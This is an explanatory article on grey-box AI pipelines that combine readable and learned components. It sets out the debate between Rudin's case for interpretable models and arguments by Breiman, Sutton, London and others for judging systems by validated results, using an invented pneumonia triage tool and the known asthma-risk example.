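# Grey-box pipelines: combining human-readable and learned components in AI systems

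## What a grey-box pipeline is and the two standards it must meet

A grey-box pipeline is an AI system that combines at least one part that people can understand with at least one part that is learned from data and whose inner workings they cannot understand. Engineers have built such systems to control buildings, predict lake temperatures and recognise objects in photographs. They are useful because each part can supply what the other lacks. People can inspect written knowledge, but it has gaps. A learned model can fill gaps that nobody knows how to describe, though it is hard to check how it does so.

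A model is a procedure that turns an input into an output, for instance a patient's record into an estimate of risk. If a suitably trained person can follow the steps, the model is a white box. A linear model, the usual example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get its prediction. With a black box, people can only compare the inputs with the outputs. The typical black box is a deep neural network, a program containing a very large number of adjustable values. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the values to shrink the difference. Together, the final values produce good predictions, but nobody can read them as a list of reasons.

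A component is one part of a system, with a defined input and output, so that engineers can test it separately. A pipeline is a set of components joined together. (Machine-learning engineers also call the stages of developing a model a pipeline, from collecting the data to putting the model into service. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, use the word that way.)

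A hypothetical hospital tool advises doctors whether to admit a patient with suspected pneumonia. Its first component is a neural network that reads the chest X-ray and reports one named finding, or concept: whether there is fluid in the lung. Its second component is a points score that the hospital's doctors wrote. The score gives 2 points for fluid in the lung and uses the patient's chart to add 2 points for low blood oxygen, 1 for age over 65 and 1 for a history of asthma. At 3 points or more, the tool advises admission. (The numbers are made up and have no clinical standing.) A doctor can redo the scoring by hand, but nobody can redo the network's computation that way.

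### Coherence and correspondence

A doctor might ask whether the tool's advice was right, or whether the tool reached it in a sensible way. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond separated these two standards in research on human judgement. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, quotes the definitions from Hammond's 1996 book. In correspondence research, researchers test whether a judgement matches the facts, even if no one can justify or describe the thinking behind it. In coherence research, they test whether the thinking is rational, for example whether it is internally consistent, even if the judgement is inaccurate. Someone who thinks "rain and wind tomorrow" is more likely than "rain tomorrow" fails on coherence whatever the weather does. Hammond argued that the choice of standard affects conclusions about human competence, since people often look irrational when researchers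 test them for coherence and well adapted when researchers test them for correspondence.

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies both standards to machines. It links coherence with white boxes and correspondence with black boxes. A component is coherent if it works in a way that agrees with what informed people accept as good reasons. This definition is wider than Hammond's, which concerned how one person's judgements fit together or meet a formal rule, and is closer to what Dunwoody calls interpersonal coherence. Correspondence means that the component's output matches the facts or achieves the task, however it was produced.

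A sound procedure can give a wrong answer. Early medical expert systems followed rules their builders had collected from specialists, and Broniatowski points out that such a system can go wrong when patients leave out information because they do not know the program needs it or do not trust the program with it. In the invented hospital, a patient aged 50 with fluid in the lung and a history of asthma should score 3 and get a bed. If she never mentions the asthma, the tool follows every step correctly but scores her 2 and advises sending her home. The problem also occurs on a larger scale in medicine. Dunwoody summarises the physician Thomas Tape's argument that many treatments survive because the theory behind them is persuasive, despite evidence that they do not work.

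The opposite failure, a correct prediction made for a bad reason, is harder to notice. Broniatowski quotes an account of models that researchers trained on the records of pneumonia patients. The models learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below that of other patients. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit would turn away asthmatic patients, even though intensive care was the reason for their lower risk.

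Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a similar mistake from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers used children's chest scans as the comparison group for scans of Covid patients, so their models learned to tell adults from children instead of detecting Covid.

In both cases the model corresponds to the data at hand but would fail in use. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a system by results alone, because a good score on old records is evidence of good results only if the records resemble the situation in which people will use the system. Checking the model's reasons can expose the problem before patients are harmed, but it cannot replace measuring the results, as the patient with the unmentioned asthma shows. Hammond favoured a middle approach that draws on both standards, particularly in matters of policy, according to the FABBS profile *Kenneth Hammond, PhD*.

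### What different authors mean by "grey box"

In engineering, a grey box is a partial theory that data complete. Takeishi and Kalousis (2022), in *Deep Grey-Box Modeling With Adaptive Data-Driven Models*, write a simple case as

$$y = f_T(x;\theta_T) + f_D(x;\theta_D) + e$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ the quantity to predict. The term $f_T$ comes from theory, such as the equations of a physical process, and $f_D$ is a model learned from data. Their adjustable values are $\theta_T$ and $\theta_D$, and $e$ is the remaining error. Even engineers do not agree on how much of the model must come from data. *Machine Learning for Smart and Energy-Efficient Buildings* (2022), a review, calls the definition "still ambiguous". "Grey-box" can describe a hybrid of physical equations and a learned model, but also a resistor-capacitor network, which models heat flow in a building as current in a simple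 electrical circuit and may contain no black box.

Machine-learning authors tend to use "grey-box" to mean a mixture of models. *A Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (Yue, 2024) counts as grey any ensemble that contains both white-box and black-box models, such as a linear regression and a neural network. This usage does not require any theory of the subject being modelled.

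Broniatowski uses "grey box" in another sense, to mean a system that can give the rationale for a decision in terms of the system's purpose, without a full account of its mechanism. He takes the idea from human experts, who can often say why they acted but not exactly how they reached their decision.

These definitions pick out different systems, so a result about one kind of grey box may not hold for another. A resistor-capacitor network with a few fitted values is grey to some engineers and white to Yue. A single neural network with a trustworthy way of stating its rationale could be grey to Broniatowski, although it has no readable component. The hospital tool is grey in Yue's sense but would not yet meet Broniatowski's definition, because a doctor cannot tell from a total of 3 points what it means for this patient. The definition of a grey-box pipeline used here, a readable component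 joined to an opaque learned one, is closest to Yue's. It also covers the engineers' hybrids when the learned term is a deep network.

### Readable is not the same as human-authored

The doctors in the invented hospital wrote their score themselves, but in many papers with "grey box" or "hybrid" in the title, the readable component is learned from data. In *Greybox XAI* (2022), a neural network marks the parts of an object in a picture, a simple step turns the result into a list of parts present and absent, and a transparent model names the object from the list. People can follow the last step, but an algorithm fitted it to examples. *Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) likewise pairs a black box with an interpretable model learned from data. Yue's examples of white boxes include decision trees and linear regression, whose branches and weights usually come from data too.

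Broniatowski reproduces a rule list of this sort, which an algorithm generated to predict which customers will leave a service provider. One rule gives customers with a one-year contract who also stream films a 20% chance of leaving, compared with about 5% for the remaining customers on one-year contracts. Anyone can apply the rule, but it is much less clear that anyone could defend it or say whether it will hold next year.

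A human-authored component starts from a reason someone was prepared to give, whereas a learned rule starts from a pattern, and a person has to supply the reason afterwards, if there is one. A doctor can read a learned rule such as "asthma lowers the risk" and remove it, but only a doctor who knows the subject will do so, and Broniatowski stresses how much these models require of their readers. Experts who write rules also forget exceptions. Some components are partly written and partly learned, as when scientists write the equations of a physical model and then tune its values to measurements, which they often do. It is still worth asking of any grey-box paper who or what chose the content of the readable part, because evidence that a learned rule list performs well does not show that rules written by experts would.

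### Writing the standards down

Correspondence has a standard mathematical form. Let $f(x)$ be the system's output for a case $x$, let $y$ be the true outcome, and let $L$ be a loss, a number that grows with the seriousness of the mistake. The expected error is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(f(x), y)\,]$$

that is, the average loss over the cases the system will meet. Developers estimate it on cases that they kept out of training. For the hospital tool, $L$ might be 0 for good advice, 1 for an unnecessary admission and 10 for sending home a patient who then deteriorates. Choosing those numbers is a value judgement, but once the hospital has chosen them the calculation is routine.

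For coherence, one option is to ask experts for a list of $m$ requirements and count how many the component satisfies:

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j(f)$$

where $s_j(f)$ is 1 if the component meets requirement $j$ in every case tested and 0 otherwise. The doctors might require that a history of asthma never lowers the score, and that worse blood oxygen never does either. If they list ten requirements and the component meets nine, $C$ is 0.9.

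*Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (2017) reports both kinds of measure for models that predict water temperature in lakes. The measure of correspondence is the root mean squared error, a typical size of error in degrees Celsius. The measure of coherence is based on the physical rule that denser water lies deeper. The researchers use a known equation to convert each predicted temperature into a density, then calculate the share of time-steps at which the predicted density falls with depth. On Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota, the physical model had an error of 1.69 degrees and almost never broke the rule. An ordinary neural network cut the error to 1.18 degrees but broke the rule at about 73% of time-steps. A network that took the physical model's output as an extra input and was penalized in training for breaking the rule had an error of 0.73 degrees and almost no violations. Checking the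 rule requires no temperature measurements, so the researchers could also do it at hundreds of thousands of points where nobody had measured the temperature.

A model that breaks fewer rules is not necessarily more accurate. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained models on UK Biobank data to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within each period from one to ten years. The risk over a longer period cannot be lower than over a shorter one. Around 20% of patients got at least one set of predictions that broke this rule from logistic regression, and about as many did from random forests (large collections of decision trees). The share was over 99% for neural networks and for XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. The random forests had the fewest violations but the worst accuracy at the five-year mark. Logistic regression is a standard white box, so a person could have understood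 all ten of its models and still received contradictory predictions from them.

Another problem is how to count violations. *ROAD-R* (2022) supplies 243 written requirements for models that label road scenes, such as that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. It reports both the percentage of predictions that break at least one requirement and the percentage of requirements that at least one prediction breaks. Suppose two models each make 100 predictions. The first makes one bad prediction that breaks 50 requirements, while the second breaks the same single requirement in 90 predictions. The first model looks far better on the first measure (1% against 90%) but far worse on the second (about 21% against 0.4%). Neither measure gives extra weight to the requirements that protect people's lives. The results also depend on which requirements are included. *ROAD-R* kept only those that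 every human label in its dataset satisfied, so a single labelling mistake can remove a sensible rule.

A deeper difficulty is that most of these checks test outputs, whereas coherence concerns the steps that lead to them. A model's outputs could be consistent with the density of water at every depth even if no physicist would accept the steps that produced them. Requirements on the steps, such as the one on asthma, come closer to testing coherence. They are easy to check in a points score but hard to check in a neural network.

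So coherence has no agreed measure, partly because the concept has no agreed definition. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction*, shows that psychologists have extended Hammond's vague original distinction in several ways. He would prefer that they drop the terms "coherence" and "correspondence" and talk about following rules and achieving goals. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that research on readable models has also failed to formalise a shared definition of interpretability. Any coherence score is therefore only as good as the list of requirements it is based on, and two teams with different lists cannot compare their scores.

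### Where the views part

Few people would reject either standard outright, but people disagree about what to do when the two conflict. Much of this disagreement depends on three questions that evidence can help answer.

One question is how much accuracy is lost by making a system readable. De Santis, a researcher who builds image classifiers that base their decisions on named concepts, told MIT News in March 2026 that black-box models still outperform his team's, but it is disputed whether such a gap is general. Another question is whether the readable part really determines the output. The hospital's X-ray network might report fluid in the lung when it has detected some other sign of severe illness, and the doctors' score would then add 2 points for something they never considered. The last question is whether people make better decisions when they can see a readable component. A doctor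 who can see the points might notice that asthma is missing, or might trust the total more than she should because the sum is easy to follow.

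## The view that every deployed component should be readable

One way to ensure that the readable part determines the output is to use only readable components. The invented hospital could drop its X-ray network, ask a radiologist whether there is fluid in the lung, and use the doctors' score for the rest. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for building high-stakes systems this way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, it suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are.

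Rudin's rule would ban every black box only if a readable model could always match it. She wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, after working on health care, criminal justice, electricity supply and lending. She argues that explaining a black box afterwards is not good enough, and that a readable model of similar accuracy usually exists.

### An explanation is a second model

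Developers often keep the black box and add a post-hoc explanation, produced after training. The explanation usually comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first one's outputs. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if the second model computed exactly what the first does, nobody would need the first. If the two models agree on 90% of patients, the explanation fails for one patient in ten. A doctor could notice those failures by comparing the two outputs, but would find it much harder to notice when the models give the same output for different reasons.

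Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of the behaviour of a model that never receives it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through age and criminal history. Which factors a model actually uses can matter in law. Broniatowski quotes a US credit regulation that requires lenders who refuse an application to accurately describe the factors they actually considered. An explanation that predicted the refusals well but named other factors would not meet this requirement.

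Explanations of image classifiers often leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's output. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the argument a matter of definition in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They reason that if the explanatory model were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box, so a post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. That conclusion is too strong, because an incomplete explanation can still be true. For example, a statement that the X-ray network would have changed its answer if one patch of the image had been darker can be true, even if it tells a doctor little about the rest of the computation. Rudin herself accepts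 that many of these methods usefully summarize a model's predictions, but she objects to calling the summaries explanations.

Some of her other arguments concern the people who use the system. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who cannot see the formula may not know to allow for it. The score also needs more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). These are really arguments against secrecy and length. Experts designed COMPAS, and according to Rudin people could read it if the company published it.

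### Why a readable model is likely to exist

Statisticians speak of the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Leo Breiman used the name for data that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

$$S_\theta = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{R}(f) \le \hat{R}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

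Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models under consideration, $\hat{R}(f)$ is a model's average loss on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest loss, and $\theta$ is the tolerance. If the best model errs on 15% of patients and $\theta$ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that errs on 16% or fewer.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a large Rashomon set probably contains a readable model. Two patients with identical charts can have different outcomes, and no model can predict that difference from the charts. A very flexible model fits some of this noise in its training data and then does worse on new patients. Its advantage over simpler models shrinks, so more models perform about equally well and belong to the Rashomon set. A large Rashomon set is likely to include neighbourhoods of similar models.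 Simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so a neighbourhood of complicated models will often contain a simple one.

Semenova and colleagues looked for signs of this in 52 public data sets. In all 52, as they allowed more complicated models, the lowest error first fell and then levelled off, while good models became a smaller share of all the models available. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) reports calculations on 19 data sets that also show good models making up a larger share of the simpler classes. Neither result guarantees that a particular hospital will find a readable model that is good enough. The hospital can get a clue with little effort by running several standard methods on its data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search is worthwhile.

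Models in the Rashomon set may make different predictions for individual patients while being equally accurate overall. Doctors can therefore choose the model whose reasoning makes sense to them without losing accuracy. Rudin counts this freedom as an advantage.

The argument depends on noise, however, and Rudin says the effect may be weaker where the input practically determines the answer, as when a model identifies a chair in a photograph. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

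### How rule lists and additive models work

A rule list is a series of if-then rules that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that fits. Rudin gives a list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The list therefore predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record.

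People could easily have written these rules, but the CORELS algorithm found them in records from Broward County, Florida, where they were about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list gets wrong, and the size is the number of rules. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule removes errors on at least 1% of the cases. Older methods usually add one condition at a time and keep whatever helps, and Rudin says they might use 200 conditions where 5 would do. CORELS can prove that its list is the best possible, using theorems that allow it to discard most other lists without examining them. It took less than a minute on the Florida problem.

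A rule list has to cut age into bands, whereas a generalized additive model can use a curve. With pairwise terms, its formula is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The starting value is $\beta_0$. Each $f_j$ is a curve that turns one input, such as age, into an amount to add or subtract. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of inputs, so that low blood oxygen can count for more in an old patient than in a young one. Most models include only a few of the possible pairs. When $y$ is a yes-or-no outcome such as death, $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is its probability $p$, and the link function $g$ is usually the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The terms can then add up to any number without producing a probability below 0 or above 1.

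Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. A patient's age adds 0.35, her low blood oxygen adds 0.5, the combination of the two adds 0.1, and her asthma subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.55, or a risk of about 17.5%. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the total rises to −1.25 and the risk to about 22%.

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs. This is often too restrictive. In criminal justice, for example, Rudin expects the risk of reoffending to fall with age and then level off, which a straight line cannot represent.

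*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a modern version, the explainable boosting machine. Training adjusts the curve for one input very slightly, moves on to the next input, and cycles through the inputs many times, so their order does not matter. The finished curves work as lookup tables. People can view each curve as a graph and each pairwise term as a heat map (*Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, 2023).

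The larger the resulting model, the harder it is to read. Rudin has in mind models that fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, but an additive model can have dozens of graphs. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), a review, acknowledges that such modular models are harder to understand than models with very few parts or models that a person can work through in full.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces the asthma rule to a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. A program that learned readable rules produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers inferred that the networks had learned it too.

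They knew how to repair that fault, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they worried about faults they could not see. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

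The records were correct, but they mostly showed how likely asthmatic patients were to die after intensive care. To decide on admission, a doctor needs to know how likely such a patient is to die if the hospital sends her home. More records of the same kind would only have made the models more confident, and hospitals could not ethically send asthmatic patients home at random to measure the risk of doing so.

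Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, and trained an additive model on it. The model had 46 single terms and 10 pairwise terms, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs, and was at least as accurate as the other methods they tried. The asthma term was again negative. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The graph for heart rate had a gap between 40 and 120 because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

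An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates an editing tool with which a user sets the predicted risk for asthmatic patients to average. The paper calls this a conservative edit, since their true risk may be higher. The user also smooths a sudden rise in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests another repair: adding an input that correlates strongly with asthma and retraining the model, after which the asthma term would probably become positive. A record of intensive care might be such an input, but that information isn't available yet when a patient arrives.

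Old records cannot show that any of these repairs is right. The repaired model may even score slightly worse on them, because asthmatic patients in the records did survive more often. A hospital that judged the two versions by their scores on those records could choose the dangerous one.

### Using a black box only to build

A ban on deploying black boxes still allows developers to use them during development. Rudin would use one to find out what accuracy is achievable. Pintelas and colleagues (2020) trained a black box on cases with known answers, used it to label further cases, and then trained a readable model on the enlarged data set. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a related framework in which a complex model supervises the construction of a simpler one by passing on informative features.

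Such methods are attractive when labels are scarce, as they often are in medicine. The finished model runs without a black box, and people can inspect all of it. But it can still inherit the black box's mistakes, and someone would have to read it to find them. If a network had learned that asthma lowers the risk, the readable model would learn the same pattern from the network's labels, and the extra cases would make that pattern look better supported than it was.

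*AI to Learn 2.0* (Shintani, 2026) extends the idea from models to any work done with AI in education, research training and similar fields. People may use opaque AI to explore, draft and form hypotheses, but others must be able to use, check, hand over and justify the final product without that AI. The product comes with a record of how it was made, a statement of where it is valid, a rule for what to do when it fails, and a note of the resources it needs. A reviewer scores the work on seven dimensions, and a low score for remaining opacity is enough to fail it. If the work is supposed to develop or demonstrate a person's ability, that person must also be able to explain it or apply it elsewhere.

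Under such a test, the hospital could use a neural network to help design its points score, but it could not keep the X-ray network, because the tool needs that network for every new patient. Shintani's worked examples of the scoring illustrate how the scheme would operate but cannot show that it improves anyone's work.

### Objections

The hospital's doctors wrote their score by hand, and the history of hand-written systems is discouraging. The specialists who supplied rules for the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s found it hard to put what they knew into words, and cases kept arising that no rule covered. Each exception needed a new rule, which could conflict with the old ones, and the collection became difficult to maintain. Even a short score is hard to write, and one of Rudin's medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before an algorithm helped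 him finish.

Rudin proposes letting an algorithm write the rules and having experts check them. This is a good way to get knowledge out of experts, since a doctor can probably spot a bad rule about asthma more easily than she can list in advance every constraint a model should satisfy. But the resulting component is no longer written by people.

A more serious difficulty is that readable models need meaningful inputs. The pneumonia data included findings such as fluid around the lung, which somebody had already read from the X-rays. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a doctor. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to name the bird. People can see which parts the network matched, and the matches determine the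 answer. However, the network also learns how to measure similarity, and people cannot follow that step, so it is a grey-box pipeline by the definitions used here.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. It has a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, just before its output. The last step adds up the concepts' contributions, so users can see how much each one affected the text and can strengthen or suppress it. However, part of each prediction bypasses the named concepts, and a large neural network still computes the concepts themselves. Guide Labs reports that, in its own tests, the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar models trained with more computing power.

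Finally, a simple model can be wrong, as the logistic regression was about asthma. Rudin claims that people can find and dispute mistakes more easily in a readable model, but this is useful only if someone with the right knowledge examines the model. She does not claim that readable models reveal causes, and notes that past crimes help to predict future arrests without causing them.

### A defence of explanations added afterwards

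*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that an opaque model can earn trust by being reliable, and that requiring full access to its reasoning is unnecessarily strict. Oh compares such models to human experts, who often make good decisions and then give reasons that do not match what they paid attention to at the time. People trust these experts anyway because of their record.

Oh is mainly concerned with science, where researchers want to learn about the world as well as the model. A post-hoc method might indicate that a diagnostic model relies heavily on some protein. Researchers can test this hypothesis in the laboratory, and the result helps them decide how to interpret the model next time. The explanation can be incomplete as long as its users state its limits and check it against evidence. Scientists already learn from simplified models they know are partly false.

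This defence is reasonable, but it covers a narrower practice than the one Rudin attacks. Oh sets aside secret models and generative ones, and assumes that the explanation method captures something real about the model. That assumption rules out a lot, since Oh cites research in which many popular methods did no better than random guessing. The comparison with human experts also has a weakness, because the pneumonia networks had an excellent record too, on patients whom hospitals had already treated.

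Post-hoc methods are easier to defend as a way of finding faults before a system goes into use, when researchers can still test a doubtful explanation before anyone relies on it. Testing would come too late for an asthmatic patient whom a hospital has already wrongly sent home. Rudin mentions a chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine and not the state of the patient's lungs. She says that even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed the problem.

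## The view that systems should be judged by their results

A hospital that cares only about whether patients get the right treatment could compare tools by how often their advice turns out well, and ignore how they work. People who take this view put correspondence first. They object to accepting worse results for the sake of readability, but not necessarily to readable models themselves.

### Breiman's case for prediction

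In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Nature turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into an outcome, such as survival, by a process nobody can see directly. One culture assumes a form for the process, for instance that the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise, then estimates the weights and treats them as information about nature. The other treats the process as unknown and looks for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he argued for the second.

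Breiman's main complaint was that a model's weights describe the model, and describe nature only if the model resembles it. The usual tests of fit are poor at detecting when it doesn't. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to check how well a model predicts data that was not used to fit it.

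Breiman also drew a warning from the Rashomon effect, which Rudin treats as good news because it lets people choose a readable model. If several equally accurate equations differ in which inputs are important, someone who reads only one of them gets a clear explanation that may well be wrong.

In Breiman's experience, accuracy usually required complexity. A random forest trains many decision trees on slightly different samples of the data, considers a random selection of inputs at each branch, and combines the trees' predictions by majority vote. Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all of them. The error rate fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes records, so the gain depends heavily on the problem. He graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

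One of Breiman's examples uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression with all 19 inputs reduced it to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%. In the logistic regression, inputs 7 and 11 looked most important, but a regression that used only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone. To find out which inputs mattered most to the forest's predictions, Breiman scrambled the values of one input at a time and measured how much the errors increased. Inputs 12 and 17, which are highly correlated with each other, stood out. A logistic regression on input 12 alone then had an error rate of 15.7%, so the forest had helped him find a readable model that was more accurate than the original one with 19 inputs.

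Breiman concluded that the goal of analysis is accurate information, and that readability is only one way to get it. His example is small, so the gap between 17.4% and 12.3% amounts to only about eight patients. In a comment published with the article, the statistician Brad Efron warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers can easily choose favourable examples or put less effort into tuning the old method.

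Breiman's reply to his critics also shows how this view can go wrong. He describes a money manager who chose stocks with large neural networks, fitted simple trees to the networks' outputs, and showed clients the trees to keep them happy. Breiman wrote that interpretability was a secondary goal that "can be finessed". The clients saw a second model that may have differed from the one used to invest their money, a practice Rudin attacks.

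### Sutton's case for computation

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Sutton (2019) argues that over seventy years of AI research, researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps in the short term, but progress levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes the hand-built one. Sutton attributes this pattern to computation becoming steadily cheaper. The two methods he thinks can make use of almost unlimited computation are search, which examines many possible moves or answers, and learning.

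He supports the claim with the histories of chess, Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition. Some entrants relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used statistical models built on less of this knowledge and did much more computation, and the statistical models won. Deep networks later used even less human knowledge and performed much better.

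If Sutton is right, a human-authored component may help a grey-box pipeline today but limit it later. The hypothetical hospital's points score uses four findings, and it would still use four after the hospital had collected a million more records, whereas a network could learn from those records.

However, Sutton's examples are mostly tasks with plentiful data or clear scores. A Go program can play itself millions of times and learn the result of every game, but a hospital cannot produce more pneumonia patients to train on. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, agrees that Sutton's lesson "keeps winning", but asks for what range of problems this is true. The winning systems also still contain some human ideas. Sutton notes that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across a whole picture. His claim is also about the long run, whereas a hospital has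 to choose a tool with the data and computers it has now.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often do not know why a treatment works. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote two of his examples before disagreeing with him. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, although it is still uncertain why it works.

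Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this theory was false. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing is a better reason to trust a treatment than an explanation of how it works. He thinks the same applies to AI.

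London adds that the alternative to a black box is often a clinician whose judgement is also opaque. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he says that professionals routinely overestimate how well they diagnose and predict, and undervalue actuarial methods, which calculate risks from past records.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that this is a powerful argument against rejecting all opaque systems. But it does not show that readability is worthless, since a doctor could sensibly prefer an aspirin whose mechanism she understood if it worked equally well.

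### Validation in place of explanation

Judging systems by their results requires measuring those results properly. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) want regulators to make validation a central requirement for high-stakes AI. They use "validation" to mean checking that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They propose that developers validate a system before and after release, and that independent bodies evaluate high-risk systems. Public money would pay for shared test data and computing resources so that small firms could afford the tests. Developers would also have to document their data, methods and known limitations, and sensitive uses would need a fallback such as human oversight. Liability for failures would give developers a financial reason to test thoroughly.

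The two legal scholars argue for relying on validation when explanation is not feasible. Explanations can be misleading, and can increase people's trust in a system even when its recommendation is wrong. Making a complicated system explainable may reduce its accuracy, delay its release or cost too much. Validation avoids these problems because testers can compare outputs with outcomes without having to explain how the system works.

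Their rules for a system would depend on both validation and explainability. An opaque system that had passed validation could be used in high-stakes work with safeguards. A readable system that had not passed could be tried in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting with lighter rules. They would consider banning a system that was both opaque and unreliable.

Validation only partly replaces explanation. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel say that it must not become an excuse for opacity, and that developers should still invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable and the benefit significant. They make a policy argument and report no experiment in which validated opaque systems did better than readable ones. They also leave open how far anyone can assess validity in systems that change, a large gap in a proposal that depends on validation.

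### The "lethal prejudice" dispute

London argues that a preference for readable models can kill people. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a dangerous disease. An opaque tool detects 90% of them and a readable one detects 85%, so a hospital that chooses the readable tool would miss 25 more patients. London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance of some benefit that makes up for such risks.

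Hatherley and colleagues reply that a tool helps patients only through what clinicians do with its output. Research they cite suggests that people often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, and that this is more common when the algorithm seems opaque. In the example, suppose doctors act on 80% of the opaque tool's correct warnings and 95% of the readable tool's, and miss the patients whose warnings they ignore. The opaque tool then leads to treatment for 360 patients and the readable one for about 404. (These rates are invented. With the same readable tool, the opaque one would come out ahead if doctors acted on more than about 90% of its warnings.)

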